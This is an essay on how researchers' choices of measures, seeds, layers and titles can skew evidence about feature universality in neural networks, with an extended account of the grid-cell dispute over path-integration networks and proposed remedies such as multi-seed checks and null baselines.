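People tend to study features they can recognise. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that the field can succeed only if humans can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise. They call the conjecture that humans can do this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They also note that networks often rely on concepts that are not obvious to people. A search for recognisable features would miss these concepts.

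Cataloguing only the features that people can easily interpret could make features seem more universal than they are. Paulo and Belrose found that recurring SAE entries were easier to interpret on average, measured by how well an automatic description of each entry predicted when it was active. Suppose that 30% of entries recur, and that people can interpret 80% of those but only 40% of the others. Out of every 100 entries, they could interpret 24 that recur and 28 that don't, so 46% of the entries in their catalogue would recur, compared with 30% of all entries. The 80% and 40% are invented, but any catalogue of easily interpreted entries would overstate the share that recur.

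Something similar may have happened with image models. Curve detectors are the best-known example of a recurring feature, but 92% of the fourth-layer units that Li, Yosinski and colleagues compared had no close match.

The choice of measure can also affect which results are reported. Huh and colleagues reported that they had switched to a nearest-neighbour measure after finding only a very weak trend with CKA, and nearest neighbours later proved less prone to chance agreement. Changing the measure after a disappointing result can therefore be an improvement, but readers can judge this only if researchers disclose the change.

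Earlier studies found that more than 90% of SAE entries recurred across seeds in GPT-2, whereas Paulo and Belrose found 30% in Llama 3 8B. Both figures could be right, since the earlier studies used smaller dictionaries and a different type of SAE. Balagansky and colleagues matched SAE entries between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that these SAEs had all started from the same seed, so the matches probably depended partly on their shared starting point. By contrast, the proportion of shared entries hardly changed when Paulo and Belrose replaced one-to-one matching with a simpler rule that let several entries share a partner.

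### Choosing what to report

Reporting only the best-matching pair of layers biases results towards convergence, and Gröger and colleagues call it "widespread practice". When they corrected for this and for layer width, most of the apparent global convergence between vision and language models disappeared. This is the clearest case in which a common reporting practice changed a conclusion about universality. It doesn't show that researchers reported the best pair because they expected convergence. They also had a practical reason to search all the layers, since they rarely know which ones correspond.

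A single run can mislead even when researchers don't expect universality. In a control experiment, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed randomly chosen attention heads from Pythia 1B. With the one random selection used throughout the paper, the measured rate rose from 4% to 36%. Eight further selections averaged 8%, and none exceeded 28.3%, but in OLMo 1B the original selection was typical. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) reports an odd curve that appeared in the original run but not with other seeds. The original run had used the first prompts on a list instead of a random sample, and in the smallest sets these were all positive reviews. Both papers' own repeat analyses revealed these problems.

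Researchers also decide how much to say about the parts that don't match. Gurnee and colleagues sorted GPT-2's universal units into families, but described the remaining 98.7% of GPT-2 medium's units mostly through summary statistics. Unmatched parts can still have a clear meaning. For example, a report on matched entries alone would have left out an entry in one of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs that responded to common words in legal and formal text. Its nearest counterpart in the other SAE responded to punctuation and short connecting words.

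Finally, researchers choose what a paper's title emphasizes. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* reports that 1% to 5% of neurons are universal, while *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that 30% of features are shared in the largest model tested. The percentages aren't comparable, because the first is for neurons in different models and the second is for two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model. Still, someone who saw only the titles would probably guess that the first paper had found more in common, though both abstracts give the figures. Li, Deng and Wang (2020) titled their paper *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, and their abstract adds that the cells appear in their navigation networks "under a proper setting of training parameters". How much such titles influence beliefs about universality is unknown.

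### The dispute over grid cells

That last title comes from a dispute in neuroscience about whether a task determines the features a network learns. Grid cells are neurons in mammals' brains that help represent location. Each one fires at many places, which form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Many neuroscientists think grid cells help an animal work out where it is by adding up its own movements, a process called path integration.

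From 2018, several groups reported that artificial networks trained to do path integration developed units resembling grid cells. A paper in *Nature* said these units "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". If that were true of most such networks, it would be impressive evidence for universality, because brains and artificial networks would have solved the same problem in the same way.

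Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested the claim by training more than 11,000 networks. Each network received a starting position and a series of velocities in a simulated square arena 2.2 metres wide, and had to report its position. The researchers varied the architecture, the training procedure and the format of the reported position. They counted a network as successful if its average error was below 10 centimetres. Their test for grid cells was lenient, since a network passed if a single unit scored high enough for triangular symmetry. They also concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grid cells before.

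Most of the networks learned the task, but fewer than 10% of those that did had one or more possible grid cells. Grid cells appeared when the networks reported their position through output units that each responded to one place with a bump of activity surrounded by a ring of inhibition, but only with particular settings. None appeared when the bump had no ring, or when the networks reported their position as ordinary coordinates. The published code computed the target output differently from the formula in the papers, and networks trained on the formula as printed did not develop grid cells. In a search of related targets, only one of 1,086 runs did at least as well as the original code's target, and two runs with the same settings as that one but different seeds did poorly.

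Place cells, the neurons these output units were meant to imitate, respond to areas of different sizes, and a single cell often responds to several places. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the output units similar variety, the networks still tracked their position accurately but had no grid cells. The researchers concluded that earlier teams had effectively built the grid pattern into the training target.

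The other side had a theory of when the pattern should appear. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, considered a unit with activity g(x) at each location x, and asked which g best reproduces the output units' activity P:

minimise ‖P − g gᵀP‖² + σ(g), with gᵀg = 1

The first term measures the error in reproducing P. With a ring of inhibition around each bump, the best patterns are waves of one particular spacing. Waves in different directions do about equally well, and so do mixtures of them. The second term, σ(g), penalises negative activity. It favours a mixture of three waves at 60 degrees to one another, which produces the triangular pattern (usually called a hexagonal grid). Sorscher and colleagues found the results they expected in three quite different architectures:

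| Target activity of output units | Activity or weights of the network | Pattern that develops |
|---|---|---|
| Broad bumps, no inhibition | May be negative | Square grid |
| Bumps with a ring of inhibition | May be negative | Irregular |
| Bumps with a ring of inhibition | Not negative | Hexagonal grid |

One of the three architectures also learned hexagonal grids even though it receives no velocities and does no path integration. The evidence offered for the theory therefore suggests that the target matters more than the task.

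Sorscher and several co-authors replied to the 2022 critique later that year. According to their opponents' paper, *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), they argued that the theory had already explained the critics' results, that simple bumps could produce grids with suitable settings, and that the successful target worked for bump widths from 11 to 13 centimetres. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that the new code for simple bumps produced square grids, and only with a particular combination of training settings. Changing those settings removed the grids without making the networks worse at tracking position. They also repeated their test of bump width with networks as large as those in the reply, and again found that small changes could eliminate grid cells.

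The critics showed that learning path integration is not enough to produce grid cells in these networks, but their figure of less than 10% depends on which settings they tried. Sorscher and colleagues showed that a certain kind of target, combined with nonnegative activity, can produce hexagonal grids in several architectures, and explained why. The critics themselves think that networks can develop grid cells for good reasons. In other work, they obtained several sets of grid cells with different spacings by training networks both to track their position and to keep the representations of different places well separated.

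Much of the disagreement was about reporting. The highlights of the 2023 theory paper say that "RNNs trained to path integrate with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid cells". They don't mention the ring of inhibition, although a short summary on the same page calls it essential. Schaeffer and colleagues had good reason to object to the omission, because the same networks often fail to develop grids without that ring.

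They also suspect that researchers adjusted their designs until the units resembled the grid cells already known from brains. The sweep can't confirm this, because it shows which designs work but not how researchers arrived at them. If, for example, 10% of designs produce grid cells and a team tries 20 independent ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A paper describing only the successful design would make grid cells look much more typical than they are.

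### Negative results and missing counts

Researchers have published several findings that challenge universality, which would be less likely if expecting it kept such findings out of print. Chughtai and colleagues published evidence against strong universality, and Zhong and colleagues found networks that did not use the expected algorithm for addition. Paulo and Belrose reported that SAEs learn different features, and Gröger and colleagues presented their criticism of the Platonic hypothesis at a leading conference. Researchers who favour universality also cite such work. Gurnee and colleagues, for instance, mention the "mixed evidence" from Chughtai's group and the variety of algorithms that Zhong's group found.

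These papers show that negative results can be published, but there may still be some bias against them. Several of the papers also introduced something new, such as weak universality, the Pizza algorithm or the Aristotelian hypothesis, which is itself a claim about convergence. A study that only reported failing to find a match between two models would probably be harder to publish.

Researchers may also have an incentive to report surprising diversity, because evidence against a well-known hypothesis attracts attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later argued that the Clock and Pizza networks were much more alike than Zhong and colleagues had thought, so researchers can overstate differences as well as similarities. But this is a single case, and a disagreement about how to describe a network is not evidence of either group's motives.

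There appears to be no systematic count of single-seed studies in interpretability, nor any count of comparisons that researchers ran but never published. Without these counts, nobody can say how much expecting universality has distorted the overall record, or in which direction.

### Remedies and their costs

Repeating an analysis with several seeds is the most direct check on accidental results. Barez and colleagues propose an agreement score for K seeds:

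stability = [1 / (K(K − 1))] Σ Align(Fᵢ, Fⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j

Here Fᵢ is the set of features or circuits found with seed i, and Align measures how similar two sets are. If three seeds give pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the score is their average, 0.6. The average doesn't show how much the pairs differ, so researchers should report the individual values too.

Rerunning an analysis on an existing model usually takes little effort. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* suggests that one random selection is enough when a control has only a small effect. But the eight further selections in Pythia 1B gave values from 0.65% to 28.3%, so one small value doesn't guarantee that others would be similar.

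Training new copies of a model is expensive, and *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) notes that alternative seeds and intermediate checkpoints are unavailable for most models. Existing models are also not a representative sample, because companies and researchers built them for their own purposes. The paper recommends using collections such as Pythia and OLMo 2, and says a full solution would probably need cooperation between institutions. Until then, evidence from many seeds will come mainly from small models.

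Null baselines take much less work, since researchers can often shuffle the inputs or generate random patterns and repeat the measurement. In the grid-cell dispute, both sides compared units with smoothed random noise. Sorscher and colleagues found that the supposed grid cells in the *Nature* paper were no more grid-like than such noise. Researchers still have to choose a suitable baseline. Smoothed noise, for example, tests whether a pattern could arise by chance, but not whether path integration caused it.

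Reporting unmatched parts takes more work. Barez and colleagues recommend measuring how much of a model's behaviour the identified parts leave unexplained, and analysing the inputs on which those parts do badly. Automatic descriptions make it practical to examine the unmatched parts too. Paulo and Belrose used automatic descriptions for about 65,000 entries and tested each description on 200 passages. However, Gerasimov and colleagues found that such descriptions can score well even for a network with random weights, so people would still need to check some of them.

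Researchers could also fix their predictions, measure, threshold, layers and number of networks before seeing any results. This would prevent them from choosing the most favourable layer or threshold afterwards, but it could also commit them to a bad measure. For example, a plan to test convergence with uncorrected CKA would have produced a misleading confirmation even if they had followed it exactly.

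Fixed plans are also a poor fit for exploratory work, because researchers often don't know what to measure until they have looked. But they could explore some networks freely and make predictions about others. In the grid-cell case, a team could have settled on a design, predicted what share of networks trained from new seeds would develop grid cells, and then published the count. Journals could help by accepting these studies before the results are known, so that failed predictions are published too.
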